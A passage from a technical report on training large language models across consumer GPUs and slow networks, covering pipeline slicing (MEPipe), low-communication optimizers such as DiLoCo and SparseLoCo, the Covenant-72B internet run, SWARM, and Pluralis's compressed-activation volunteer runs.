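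Iterations per second also slightly overstate the benefit, because late updates can slow learning by up to 18%, according to Lim and colleagues. Low-communication optimizers, covered in the next section, apply similar ideas to models with billions of parameters.

### MEPipe and 64 RTX 4090s

In *MEPipe*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained much larger models on 64 RTX 4090 gaming cards, each with 24 GB of memory. They ruled out tensor parallelism because the cards have no NVLink. Their method cuts each sequence into slices and sends them through the pipeline separately. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so a card can pass on the first slice while it works on the second. The card already holds the attention data from the earlier slices, so slicing adds no traffic.

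Slicing shrinks the pipeline bubble because each slice acts like a small microbatch. It also saves memory because a card can start the backward pass after storing activations for fewer tokens. With four slices per sequence, activation memory was more than 70% lower than with other schedules.

Sun and colleagues compared the 64 RTX 4090s with 32 A100s that had NVLink and an 800 Gb/s network. Both clusters processed 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens per update.

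| Llama model | Seconds per update, 64 RTX 4090s | Seconds per update, 32 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.17 | 3.22 |
| 13B | 5.85 | 6.13 |
| 34B | 17.04 | 16.17 |

A server with eight RTX 4090s cost $30,000, compared with $150,000 for one with eight A100s, and the RTX 4090s did the same work for 40% of the price. On the RTX 4090s, MEPipe was 1.09 times as fast as the best other pipeline schedule for the 7B model, 1.36 times as fast for the 13B model and 1.22 times as fast for the 34B model.

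Each RTX 4090 ran at 116 teraFLOP/s (35% MFU) on the 13B model, about half as fast as an A100. Slow links explain only part of the low speed, because Sun and colleagues also summed products in 32-bit precision, which slows the RTX 4090. If the penalty is the same as on the RTX 5090, where Nvidia halves the speed, the cards were running at about 70% of their peak speed in that mode.

Their tests also show where slow links reduce training speed. With a small batch, splitting each sequence between two cards shortened an update of the 13B model from 3.62 to 3.20 seconds because it reduced the pipeline bubble. Splitting it among four lengthened the update to 3.77 seconds because the cards had to exchange attention data and worked less efficiently on the shorter pieces.

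A run like this does not need a very fast outer network. If each of the eight machines holds one stage of all eight pipelines for the 13B model, its network connection carries an average of 15 Gb/s of activations and their gradients, while weight gradients are averaged inside the machine. Keeping each pipeline inside one machine would require at least 62 Gb/s. The first layout uses the capped links more, but even at the host-staging speed measured on RTX 5090s, averaging the gradients would take only 0.4 seconds of each 5.85-second update.

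In the earlier estimate for a 70B model, only about 260 capped cards could work at 80% efficiency without tensor parallelism. Cutting each sequence into eight slices would raise that limit to about 2,100 cards and reduce the activations on the first card from 91 GB to about 11 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090. However, eight slices slowed the layers by 12.6% in the 13B tests, and Sun and colleagues tested pipelines of at most 16 stages, not the 80 assumed here. Clusters with NVLink could use slicing too, but on a 100 Gb/s network the gradient exchange would limit them to about 5,200 cards. That would shrink the difference between capped and NVLink clusters from ninefold to about two and a half times.

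### Which link held up training

The most direct test of the driver's effect would be to train the same model on several machines with P2P on and then off. In the closest results, Luo and colleagues tested only individual operations, and ML Engineering's *Disabling NVLink Benchmark* (2024) used only one machine. In that older test, two GPUs trained GPT-2 in 101 seconds with NVLink and 131 seconds with both NVLink and P2P disabled.

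A slow network would hide most of that difference. If two machines like those of Aceto and colleagues averaged GPT-2's gradients over 1 Gb/s Ethernet, the network transfer would take about 2 seconds, while staging the data through host memory inside each machine would take about 0.02 seconds.

There is less evidence for speeds between 10 and 400 Gb/s. The H100 experiment amounts to a test at 25 Gb/s, and the Puro-2B team's all-reduce without GPUDirect RDMA, at 71 Gb/s, roughly approximates a test on a 100 Gb/s network. Neither is a training run on consumer cards at those speeds.

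| Source | Network speed per machine | Parallelism that worked | Largest model | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues (history) | 0.1–1 Gb/s | Data, with compressed gradients | 139M | Outer link |
| Aceto and colleagues | 1 Gb/s | Pipeline | 1.5B | Outer link; also the inner link for tensor parallelism |
| Forgather (project's own documentation) | 1 Gb/s | Pipeline | 7B | Arithmetic |
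| *Data Parallelism using standard Ethernet* (personal write-up) | 10 Gb/s, later 20 | Data | 25M | Outer link at first, then arithmetic |
| *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning* (personal write-up) | 25 Gb/s achieved | None; full sharding ran very slowly | 72B | Outer link |
| Sun and colleagues | About 15 Gb/s needed (estimate for 13B) | Pipeline with sliced sequences | 34B | Probably arithmetic and memory |
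| Hanindhito and colleagues (history) | 400 Gb/s | Data, plain or sharded | 13.5B | Outer link |

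## Low-communication optimizers: from DiLoCo to Covenant-72B

Most of the slow clusters in the previous section lost time because their machines exchanged data for every weight update. A low-communication optimizer lets each machine make tens or hundreds of updates before exchanging data. Developers have used this approach to train models with up to 72 billion parameters over the public internet. If the approach removes the bottleneck between machines, the links inside each machine could matter more.

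### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide training into rounds:

1. All participants start the round with the same shared weights.
2. Each participant trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps, using AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models. It sends nothing to the others during this time.
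3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The difference, known as a pseudo-gradient, captures the combined effect of all H steps.
4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients with an all-reduce.
5. Each participant returns to the old shared weights and applies the average to them with a second, "outer" optimizer. Everyone now has the same new weights, and the next round begins.

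The outer optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. If Δ is the average pseudo-gradient and v the accumulated momentum, the outer step is

v ← μv + Δ

new weights = old weights − η(Δ + μv)

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), a replication by the company Prime Intellect, used η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the step would average the participants' weights, but Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gives much better models.

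DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary data parallelism, because the copies learn from different data and drift apart between exchanges. A larger H reduces traffic but allows more drift. With eight participants and 500 times less communication, Douillard and colleagues matched the results of synchronising at every step, though only on models of up to 400 million parameters.

### How much traffic it saves

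One DiLoCo exchange is as large as one exchange of gradients, so exchanging once every H steps cuts average traffic by a factor of H. If participants on 1 Gb/s connections train a model with 10 billion parameters and exchange four-byte gradients at every step, each one sends about 80 GB per step, which takes 640 seconds. Exchanging once every 100 steps reduces the average to 6.4 seconds per step, and sending one byte per value reduces it further to 1.6 seconds.

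SparseLoCo, the optimizer behind Covenant-72B, compresses the pseudo-gradients much further. It divides them into chunks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). This shrinks a chunk from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant records what it left out and adds 95% of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so small changes that persist eventually get sent.

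For a 72B model, each participant uploads about 2 GB per round. Downloads are larger because each participant picks different values to send and must fetch everyone else's. With 20 participants, each downloads 37 GB. With more than about 70, each would download more than in an ordinary all-reduce with one byte per value, so this kind of compression works best with a moderate number of participants.

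### Three runs over the internet

Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four servers in Canada, Finland and two US states, connected at 127 to 935 Mb/s. In each cycle, the servers trained independently for about 67.5 minutes and then spent 5 minutes averaging, so communication took 6.9% of the time.

That low figure depended on 500 local steps per round, which made the model worse. The table compares the 1.1B model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, after training it in four ways.

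| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One participant, a quarter of the data | 11.85 |
| Four participants, exchange every 500 steps | 11.14 |
| Four participants, exchange every 125 steps | 10.76 |
| Ordinary data parallelism | 10.52 |

With 500 local steps, the three extra participants produced only about half the improvement that data parallelism did. With 125 local steps, they produced about four fifths of it, but communication would have taken about 23% of the time on the same internet connections.

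Prime Intellect then trained a 10B model, INTELLECT-1, on a trillion tokens (*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Up to 14 servers exchanged one-byte values every 100 steps. They trained for about 38 minutes per round, then waited 7 minutes according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), or 8.3 minutes according to Lidin and colleagues. Exchanging the data during that wait implies connections of roughly 300 to 350 Mb/s.

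Covenant-72B was seven times as large. The company Covenant AI trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A blockchain-based system tested whether contributions reduced the model's error and paid participants accordingly. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called it the largest collaborative run of its kind.

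| Run | Participants | GPUs per participant | Local work per round | Wait per round | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo, 1.1B | 4 | 8 H100s | 500 steps, 67.5 min | 5 min | 7% |
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | up to 14 | 8 H100s | 100 steps, 38 min | 7–8.3 min | 16–18% |
| SparseLoCo, 8B | 15 | 8 H200s | 30 steps, 4.5 min | 12 s | 4% |
| Covenant-72B | up to 20 | 8 B200s | 30 steps, 20 min | 70 s | 5.5% |

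Lidin and colleagues say that the two SparseLoCo runs achieved these times with downloads limited to 500 Mb/s and uploads to 110 Mb/s. Those speeds are too slow to transfer the data in the reported times. For the 72B model, uploading 2 GB at 110 Mb/s would take more than two minutes, and downloading 37 GB at 500 Mb/s would take ten. The 8B run has the same problem, since the upload alone would take 16 seconds. The times would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would mean downloads at about 4 Gb/s. At the stated speeds, participants in the 72B run would have spent at most two thirds of the time computing.

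Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Meta trained its model in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, but released it in 2023, and training data have improved since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. The results show that SparseLoCo can produce a competent 72B model, but not how much better the model would have been with ordinary data parallelism.

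### Removing the wait

In the original DiLoCo, all participants stop computing during the exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times. Each fragment still crosses the network once every H steps, but the participants never send the whole model at once. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Epoch AI says the method, with four-bit values, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

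All participants still have to train in step, so a slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this requirement. A central program running on CPUs collects fragments from whichever participants are ready, gives more weight to participants that have processed more data, and sends back the result. Participants that weren't ready can catch up later.

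Google tested this with eight groups of its TPU chips, from two generations. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest even before the team added random variation. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With the new method, no group had to wait, and the model scored about the same.

The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Useful work fell to 58% with ordinary data parallelism, even when the system could continue without the failed chips, but only to 88% with eight independent groups. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, so the evidence at the larger scale comes only from simulation.

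Consumer machines that differ in age and reliability would benefit from this flexibility. But Google's test doesn't show how slow internal links would affect them, because each participant was a group of data-centre chips that shared the work on its copy of the model.

### What has to fit inside one participant

DiLoCo and its successors reduce traffic between participants, but each participant still needs a complete replica of the model. If the replica is too large for one GPU, the participant's GPUs have to exchange data during every local step, even if they rarely send data over the internet.

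In the internet runs above, every participant had at least eight data-centre GPUs. Jaghouar and colleagues mention "fast interconnect speeds" inside the servers, and Lidin and colleagues specify eight B200s. Servers with eight GPUs of these types normally have NVLink, so the servers in all four runs almost certainly had it. Covenant-72B was open to "anyone", but joining required access to such a server.

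A run that had NVLink may not have needed it. Jaghouar and colleagues kept a complete copy of their 1.1B model on every GPU, so the GPUs in a server only had to average gradients once per local step. Averaging would take about 0.26 seconds at the speed the Puro-2B team measured for eight capped RTX 5090s. A local step took about 8 seconds on H100s and would take longer on consumer cards, so the cap would have lengthened each step by at most about 3%.

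Larger models have to be divided among the cards. Training normally takes 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state. At that rate, eight 32 GB cards could hold a model with 16 billion parameters, but activations also need memory, so the practical limit is lower. DiLoCo also needs the old shared weights and the outer momentum, but only between rounds, so they can stay in main memory during training.

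INTELLECT-1 would fit in such a machine because its 10 billion parameters take up 160 GB, which leaves 12 GB free on each card. Covenant-72B would need about 1.15 TB, so each replica would need at least five capped machines.

For models that fit, sharded data parallelism would put the heaviest load on the internal links. At 150 teraFLOP/s per card, its traffic takes as long as the arithmetic when each card processes the following number of tokens per pass, whatever the size of the model:

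- about 8,900 with host staging
- about 4,800 with P2P
- about 290 with NVLink at 450 GB/s

A participant in Covenant-72B processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per local step, or about 49,000 tokens per GPU. A capped machine could divide that into five passes of nearly 10,000 tokens per GPU, each long enough for most of the transfers to happen during computation. For a model with about 10 billion parameters, the activations for each pass would take only a few gigabytes per card if the cards recomputed most of them. The cap would then slow training only slightly, provided the software overlapped transfers and computation well. A model close to the 16B limit would leave too little memory for passes that long. Splitting the model into a pipeline inside the machine would avoid most of the traffic but wouldn't make more memory available.

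A replica doesn't have to fit in one machine. Jaghouar and colleagues say their software allows a participant to consist of hundreds of machines. Several capped machines on a fast local network could also act as one participant. Over a slow network, they would need the replica-splitting methods covered in the next section.

### Keeping the model in main memory

The 16B limit assumes that the whole training state stays on the GPUs. Schultheis and Alistarh avoided this limit with LLMQ, the program that trained a 32B model at 51% MFU on four RTX 4090s. Those cards have 96 GB of memory in total, while a 32B model would need 512 GB at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

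LLMQ stores the optimizer's running statistics and the master copy of the weights in two bytes per value instead of four, and uses one-byte weights for most of the arithmetic. With two-byte gradients, this takes about 9 bytes per parameter, or 288 GB. That is still three times what the cards can hold, so LLMQ keeps much of it in main memory. In the mode that uses the least GPU memory, a GPU holds only two layers at a time, computing with one while it transfers the other. This let LLMQ train a 7B model on a single 16 GB gaming card.

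The 32B result measures only training speed. At 3,400 tokens per second, one machine would need about six years to train the model on 20 tokens per parameter. Schultheis and Alistarh completed training runs on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but they only fine-tuned the larger ones.

A second system, RoundPipe, relies even more on main memory. In *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on eight RTX 4090s in one machine. A GPU loads a few layers from main memory, runs at least eight microbatches through them, and returns the results. The next GPU takes the next group of layers. Because no layer is tied to a particular GPU, the program can spread the work evenly and keep idle time low. The CPU updates the weights while the GPUs start on the next batch, so each batch uses weights that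 are one update old.

RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing system on the same machine for models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It also reached at least 76% of the speed of the best existing systems on eight A800s, data-centre GPUs with NVLink. The A800 server cost $8.16 per hour and the RTX 4090 server $2.32.

Luo, Gao and colleagues also ran RoundPipe on the A800s without NVLink. It ranged from 2% slower to 47% faster than the best programs that could use NVLink. NVLink was therefore no great advantage for these models, at least on GPUs of that generation. Faster GPUs finish their arithmetic sooner, so they need more microbatches per load to hide the transfers.

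As with DeepSeek's HFReduce, the cap on GPU links inside a machine barely affects either system. The new limit is main memory. RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of it per parameter, and its 32B test used at least 652 GB. A 72B model would need about 1.4 TB, which is a lot for a machine built around gaming cards.

Neither team tested its system across several machines, but both systems seem well suited to low-communication training. Suppose 20 machines each ran LLMQ on the 32B model and exchanged SparseLoCo updates every 30 steps. At LLMQ's test batch of 500,000 tokens, those 30 steps would take about 74 minutes. Each machine would then upload 0.9 GB and download 17 GB. Even at 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down, the transfers would take about five and a half minutes, or 7% of the total time.

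The same approach could in principle train Covenant-72B on capped machines with enough main memory. At 150 teraFLOP/s per card, eight RTX 5090s would need about 70 minutes, or about 95 with recomputation, to do what a Covenant-72B participant did in 20. The difference comes from the slower cards, as long as the transfers stay hidden.

### The cost of more replicas

If participants are slower, a run needs more of them, and DiLoCo becomes less efficient as their number grows. Epoch AI bases its estimate of this inefficiency on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025). In that study, going from one participant to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a centralised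 run.

The same extrapolation gives a factor of about 1.8 for 20 participants and 2.4 for 100. Twenty of the LLMQ machines would ideally train the 32B model in 109 days, but would need about 195 to reach the same quality. A hundred would need about 53 days instead of 22. Going from 20 machines to 100 would therefore make the run less than four times as fast.

To match the raw computing speed of Covenant-72B's 20 participants, a developer would need about 70 machines with eight RTX 5090s each. Using 70 replicas instead of 20 would raise the compute needed by about a further 28%. Each machine would also have to download nearly 140 GB per round, which takes 37 minutes at 500 Mb/s. The slow outer network would become a serious limit again, even with SparseLoCo. Grouping the machines into fewer participants would reduce both the extra compute and the download time, but would require fast local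 networks.

The evidence on the size of the penalty is mixed. In one of Jaghouar and colleagues' tests, a 150-million-parameter model trained by eight participants performed about as well as one trained with data parallelism by the end of a long run, but clearly worse halfway through. They concluded that four participants would have been better for a shorter run.

Google's results on larger models are more encouraging. A 5B model trained on a trillion tokens by eight independent groups averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism. On image tasks it scored 58.8, compared with 58.7. The gap between this model and Google's 2B model suggests that losing a third of the compute would lower the text score by about 1.4 points. The actual drop was 0.3 points, so the penalty at this scale seems smaller than the factor of 1.5, although benchmark averages are noisy and the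 two models' training differed. The Decoupled DiLoCo team also found that the method compares better with data parallelism as models grow. None of these experiments had as many as 70 participants, let alone thousands.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth probably won't limit decentralised training soon. Its main example was INTELLECT-1, which used only the basic version of DiLoCo and one-byte values. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would allow a model about eight times as large. Covenant-72B, which was already in training, was 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1 and spent less time waiting. However, it also had faster GPUs and probably faster connections.

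Epoch AI saw the supply of computing power as the harder problem. The largest decentralised runs had used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what it estimated for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

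Epoch AI estimated that decentralised training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but thought it unlikely that they would reach the frontier this decade. It based the estimate on comparisons with two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4×10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred days of training at that rate would total about 2×10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's hardware is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a frontier model.

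Covenant-72B doesn't change that picture much. Its training took about 4.8×10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier, or growth of about fivefold per year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but on this comparison decentralised training compute grew only about as fast as frontier training compute.

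The gap in computing speed may also be larger than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9×10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. The batch size and round length that Lidin and colleagues published imply only about 8.5×10¹⁶ operations per second with all 20 participants, about 3,500 times slower than those data centres.

Growing much further would mean attracting people who don't own a server with eight data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 Mb/s. At that speed, a Covenant-72B participant's 2 GB contribution would take less than five minutes to send, but few homes have a machine that can hold the 72B model.

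## Training with one card per machine

If each machine holds only a few of the model's layers, cards with little memory can join without limiting the model's size, as Epoch AI points out. One GPU per machine is enough, so limiting the links between GPUs inside a machine has no effect. But activations, which DiLoCo participants keep inside their own servers, have to cross the internet for every microbatch.

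### Swarms instead of fixed pipelines

An ordinary pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest machine and stops if one machine disappears. SWARM parallelism, which Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, has several interchangeable machines serve each stage, and every microbatch takes its own route through them:

1. A "trainer", a small program that needs no GPU, looks up which machines currently serve the first stage.
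2. It sends the microbatch to the machine that has spent the least time on earlier requests. A machine that works twice as fast therefore gets twice as many microbatches.
3. It repeats this for each later stage. If a machine doesn't answer, the trainer avoids it for a while and tries another one in the same stage.
4. Gradients travel back through the stages. Once enough have accumulated, the machines in each stage average theirs and update the weights.

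Machines also move from idle stages to overloaded ones. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of records of cloud machines joining and leaving. Moving machines every five minutes gave 96% of the best possible throughput, compared with 83% without moves.

In SWARM, each machine keeps a queue of microbatches, so it can work on one while other microbatches are in transit. In a test with 16 V100s and 500 Mb/s connections, adding about 100 milliseconds of delay increased the time per batch from 40 to 109 minutes in a conventional pipeline, but only from 44 to 48 minutes with SWARM.

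The largest SWARM experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used 400 cloud servers that the provider could withdraw at any time, each with one T4 GPU. Over about four weeks, the model learned at a similar rate to one trained with data parallelism on 128 A100s. The SWARM model had 1.01 billion parameters, but every 16 successive layers shared one set of weights, so it needed as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model.

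Sharing weights this way suits a slow network. With shared weights, the T4s reached 92% of the throughput that Ryabinin and colleagues estimated for a perfect network, compared with 46% for ordinary layers. Faster GPUs fell further short of that estimate, and a group of 56 A100s reached 66% with shared weights and 32% without. Ryabinin and colleagues describe the network as slower than 200 Mb/s, but in their measurements a T4 needed 318 Mb/s up and 398 Mb/s down to stay fully busy, even with 8-bit activations.

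### How activations shrink a hundredfold

Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients because any error passes into the next layer and can grow. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) found that a model failed to train with three standard compression methods at or near hundredfold compression. Their method, also called Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations take less data to send. They developed it at Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet.

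The method relies on each transformer layer adding its results to its input instead of replacing it. The activations after any layer are therefore the token's original embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Each addition is the output of a weight matrix called a projection. If every projection's output is limited to the same 40 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, the sum of those outputs is too.

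The sender and receiver both store a matrix U that defines the 40 directions. They also both know E, the fixed part of the embedding, which they can look up from the token and its position. For activations X, the sender transmits

M = (X − E)U

and the receiver recovers

X = MUᵀ + E

This replaces 4,096 numbers per token with 40, about a hundredfold compression, and the same method works for the gradients in the backward pass. The recovery is exact because X − E has no component outside the 40 directions. Any loss of quality would come from restricting the model to those directions.

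Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm because projections in ordinary models drift towards a small subspace during training anyway. They also shift the subspace slowly, about every 500 steps. After 12 billion tokens, a 640-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without.

In a speed test, a 2B model on simulated 80 Mb/s connections processed 592 tokens per second with compression and 36 without. On a 100 Gb/s network it processed 603.

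The team then trained an 8B model on 64 L4 cards in eight cloud servers spread over North America, Europe and Asia. Each server had eight cards, so this didn't test single-card machines. However, the team never put neighbouring stages in the same region, so activations crossed connections of 60 to 350 Mb/s at every boundary between stages. Training was as fast as in a single region with at least 16 Gb/s, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

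### The volunteer runs

Pluralis opened its first public run, Node0-7.5B, in September 2025. Participants needed a card with at least 16 GB of memory, according to *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron. *What is Agora?*, Pluralis' overview of its training system, says the run covered 36.6 billion tokens. That is about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual 20. The overview gives no measure of the model's quality.

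The next run is much better documented. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on about 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Each worker in the run was a single GPU holding one of seven pipeline stages. Contributors needed at least:

- 24 GB of GPU memory and 80 GB of main memory
- a 200 Mb/s download connection
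- a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds

The run allowed up to 60 contributors at a time, and 330 nodes took part in total. Of these nodes, 55% used RTX 4090s or 5090s, 22% used L40S data-centre cards, and the rest used professional workstation cards. The median connection speed was 703 Mb/s.

For one 4,096-token sequence, the uncompressed activations at a stage boundary total 671 megabits. Sending them at 200 Mb/s would take more than three seconds, while a typical middle stage computed for 0.28 seconds. Hundredfold compression cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds.

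The machines in each stage also have to keep their weights in agreement. Each machine updates its own copy instead of averaging gradients with the others at every update. Every 20 updates, the machines average 5% of the weights in the background, so each weight is averaged once every 400 updates. The copies drift apart between these exchanges, so a microbatch's gradients have to return through the same machines that handled its forward pass. When Avraham and colleagues let a 1B model's gradients return through any available machine, its loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 updates.

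### How much the volunteers contributed

Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, plus four nodes in each of the five middle stages. According to its public dashboard, the company operated 92% of the computing power early in the run. In the later, stable period, the first and last stages alone accounted for 30% of the total. Nodes in those two stages matched an RTX PRO 6000, a high-end workstation card, in average speed. If the company's other nodes used the same card, it supplied about 56% of the computing power and volunteers about 44%.

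Many contributors probably weren't using home PCs. Their nodes had a median of 504 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming machine normally has, and Pluralis says its runs include cloud instances and small operators who rent out GPUs. Some machines may well have held several cards, each running as a separate worker. Only Pluralis nodes did the averaging, because an unreliable node doing it could have disrupted the whole stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

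### Speed compared with a data centre

Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second on roughly 100 GPUs, or 1,700 per GPU. Pluralis compares this with Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s, which processed 6.74 tokens per second per teraFLOP/s of peak speed. That is about 6,700 tokens per second per H100, or about four times the Pluralis-8B rate per GPU.

Much of this difference comes from the H100 being a faster chip. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per second per unit of peak speed, about 63% of the H100 figure. Its average MFU was 24%. At that rate, an RTX 5090 does about 50 teraFLOP/s of useful work, whereas the Puro-2B team got 192 teraFLOP/s from each of their 96 cards, partly by using 8-bit arithmetic.

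Several factors contribute to the gap between Pluralis-8B and the H100s. Workers recompute their activations when the gradients arrive, which alone would reduce speed by a quarter compared with a run without recomputation.

The GPUs were also busy only 54% of the time, and between 42% and 50% in the middle stages, where the volunteers worked. Some of this idle time was deliberate, because the team kept spare capacity in those stages so that volunteers leaving wouldn't slow the run. The last stage, which holds the compute-heavy output layer, limited the speed of the run. The team could have added more GPUs to it but feared that more copies would drift further apart.

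Latency seems to have limited contributors more than bandwidth did. Throughput was about the same on fast and slow connections, provided they met the 200 Mb/s minimum. It was about 40% lower for contributors with the highest latency than for those with the lowest. Latency explains only part of that difference, because more than half of the lowest-latency nodes were L40S cards, the most productive type, and none of the highest-latency nodes were.

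Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. A new worker normally starts with outdated weights, so it spends 400 updates catching up without doing any training. It then processes data for another 100 updates before its weights count towards the average. At about 50 seconds per update, the whole process takes about seven hours. With about 60 contributors present for five weeks, the average stay lasted about three days, so joining took up as much as a tenth of the volunteers' time.

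Contributors leaving did little visible harm to the model. Its loss rose briefly when many left at once around update 40,000, then recovered within a few thousand updates. In a separate test with a 1B model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the workers completed each averaging round.

### How good the model is

Avraham and colleagues report a final training loss of 2.41 for Pluralis-8B but no benchmark scores, so the model is hard to compare with others such as Covenant-72B. They also trained a reference model in a conventional cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 updates, and its loss was slightly lower.

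The reference used the same compression and partial averaging of weights, so comparing against it measures the harm done by unreliable machines but not any harm done by the methods themselves. Pluralis-8B has the width and depth of an ordinary model with about 12 billion parameters, but it has fewer parameters because its projections are restricted. The run doesn't show how much better an ordinary 12B model would have been. Earlier tests suggest that the loss is small, but the test model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had only 640 million parameters.

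The system may also be able to reach a lower loss than it did in this run. The team set the learning rate to fall gradually over 154,900 updates, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens, but stopped training after 60,000. The learning rate was then still above 60% of its peak, and models usually improve considerably as it falls.

### Whether better internal links would help

The cap had no direct effect on Pluralis-8B. Workers sent activations to each other only through trainers, so even two cards in the same machine would not have used the link between them. The lack of GPUDirect RDMA didn't matter either. Copying a compressed message to main memory takes well under a millisecond, while sending it over a 200 Mb/s connection takes about 30 milliseconds.

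A different program could assign neighbouring stages to cards in the same machine, which would avoid some trips over the internet. Capped cards could do this almost as well as cards with NVLink, because the activations for one sequence are 84 MB even uncompressed, and host staging can move that in about 5 milliseconds. For a model of this size, the cap doesn't matter with one card per machine and barely matters with several. The 37% gap in efficiency comes from the design of the system and the network outside the machine.

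Fast internal links could matter for a much larger model, because they let several cards work on the same sequence. Suppose a swarm trained the 70B model from the earlier examples on 1,280 cards, with one layer per card and 16 copies of each layer, about as many as Pluralis-8B had. If each card worked on one sequence at a time, 1,280 sequences would be in progress, more than the 1,024 in a batch. Pluralis-8B had about seven in progress per card to hide delays. At that rate, the larger swarm would have around nine batches in progress, and many gradients would be several updates out of date. Splitting each layer across eight cards would reduce the number of sequences needed, but those cards would have to exchange data over fast links in the same machine.

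### The largest models so far

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5B | 36.6B | 5 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6B | 500B | 58 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13B | 62.4B | 5 |

Pluralis gives a slightly higher total of 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B. It describes the 13B run as a systems test of a new version in which workers send activations directly to each other. Long training runs with one GPU per worker have therefore reached about 9 billion parameters, and short ones 13 billion. Covenant-72B is much larger, but its participants each had eight data-centre GPUs.

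Nearly all the evidence comes from Pluralis, although it has published its code. Another of its papers, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), calls this kind of training "now well established". That was somewhat overstated in May 2026, when the public run it cited was Node0. At least one other group is working on the problem. *ResBM* (2026) describes a different model design for pipelines on slow networks. Engineers were adding this design to IOTA, a decentralised training system.

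Pluralis has long claimed that much larger models are possible. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay on the company's website, argued that SWARM could already train models with trillions of parameters if they had enough layers. Avraham and colleagues use the square-cube argument to make a more careful case that wider layers leave more time to hide each transfer. They accept that extra stages lengthen each microbatch's route and that drift limits the number of copies. Pluralis-8B had plenty of volunteers. Of the 612 clients that tried to join, only 208 got in, mostly because the run was full.

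### Reinforcement learning with scattered machines

Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, suits scattered machines better. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers the model learns from, and the machines that generate them don't have to exchange data with each other.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this approach to train a 32B model. Scattered machines, which anyone could contribute, generated answers to maths and programming problems. A smaller group of trusted, centralised machines updated the weights and sent the new versions out through relay servers. The team reports that the trained model improved on QwQ-32B, a leading open model of that size.

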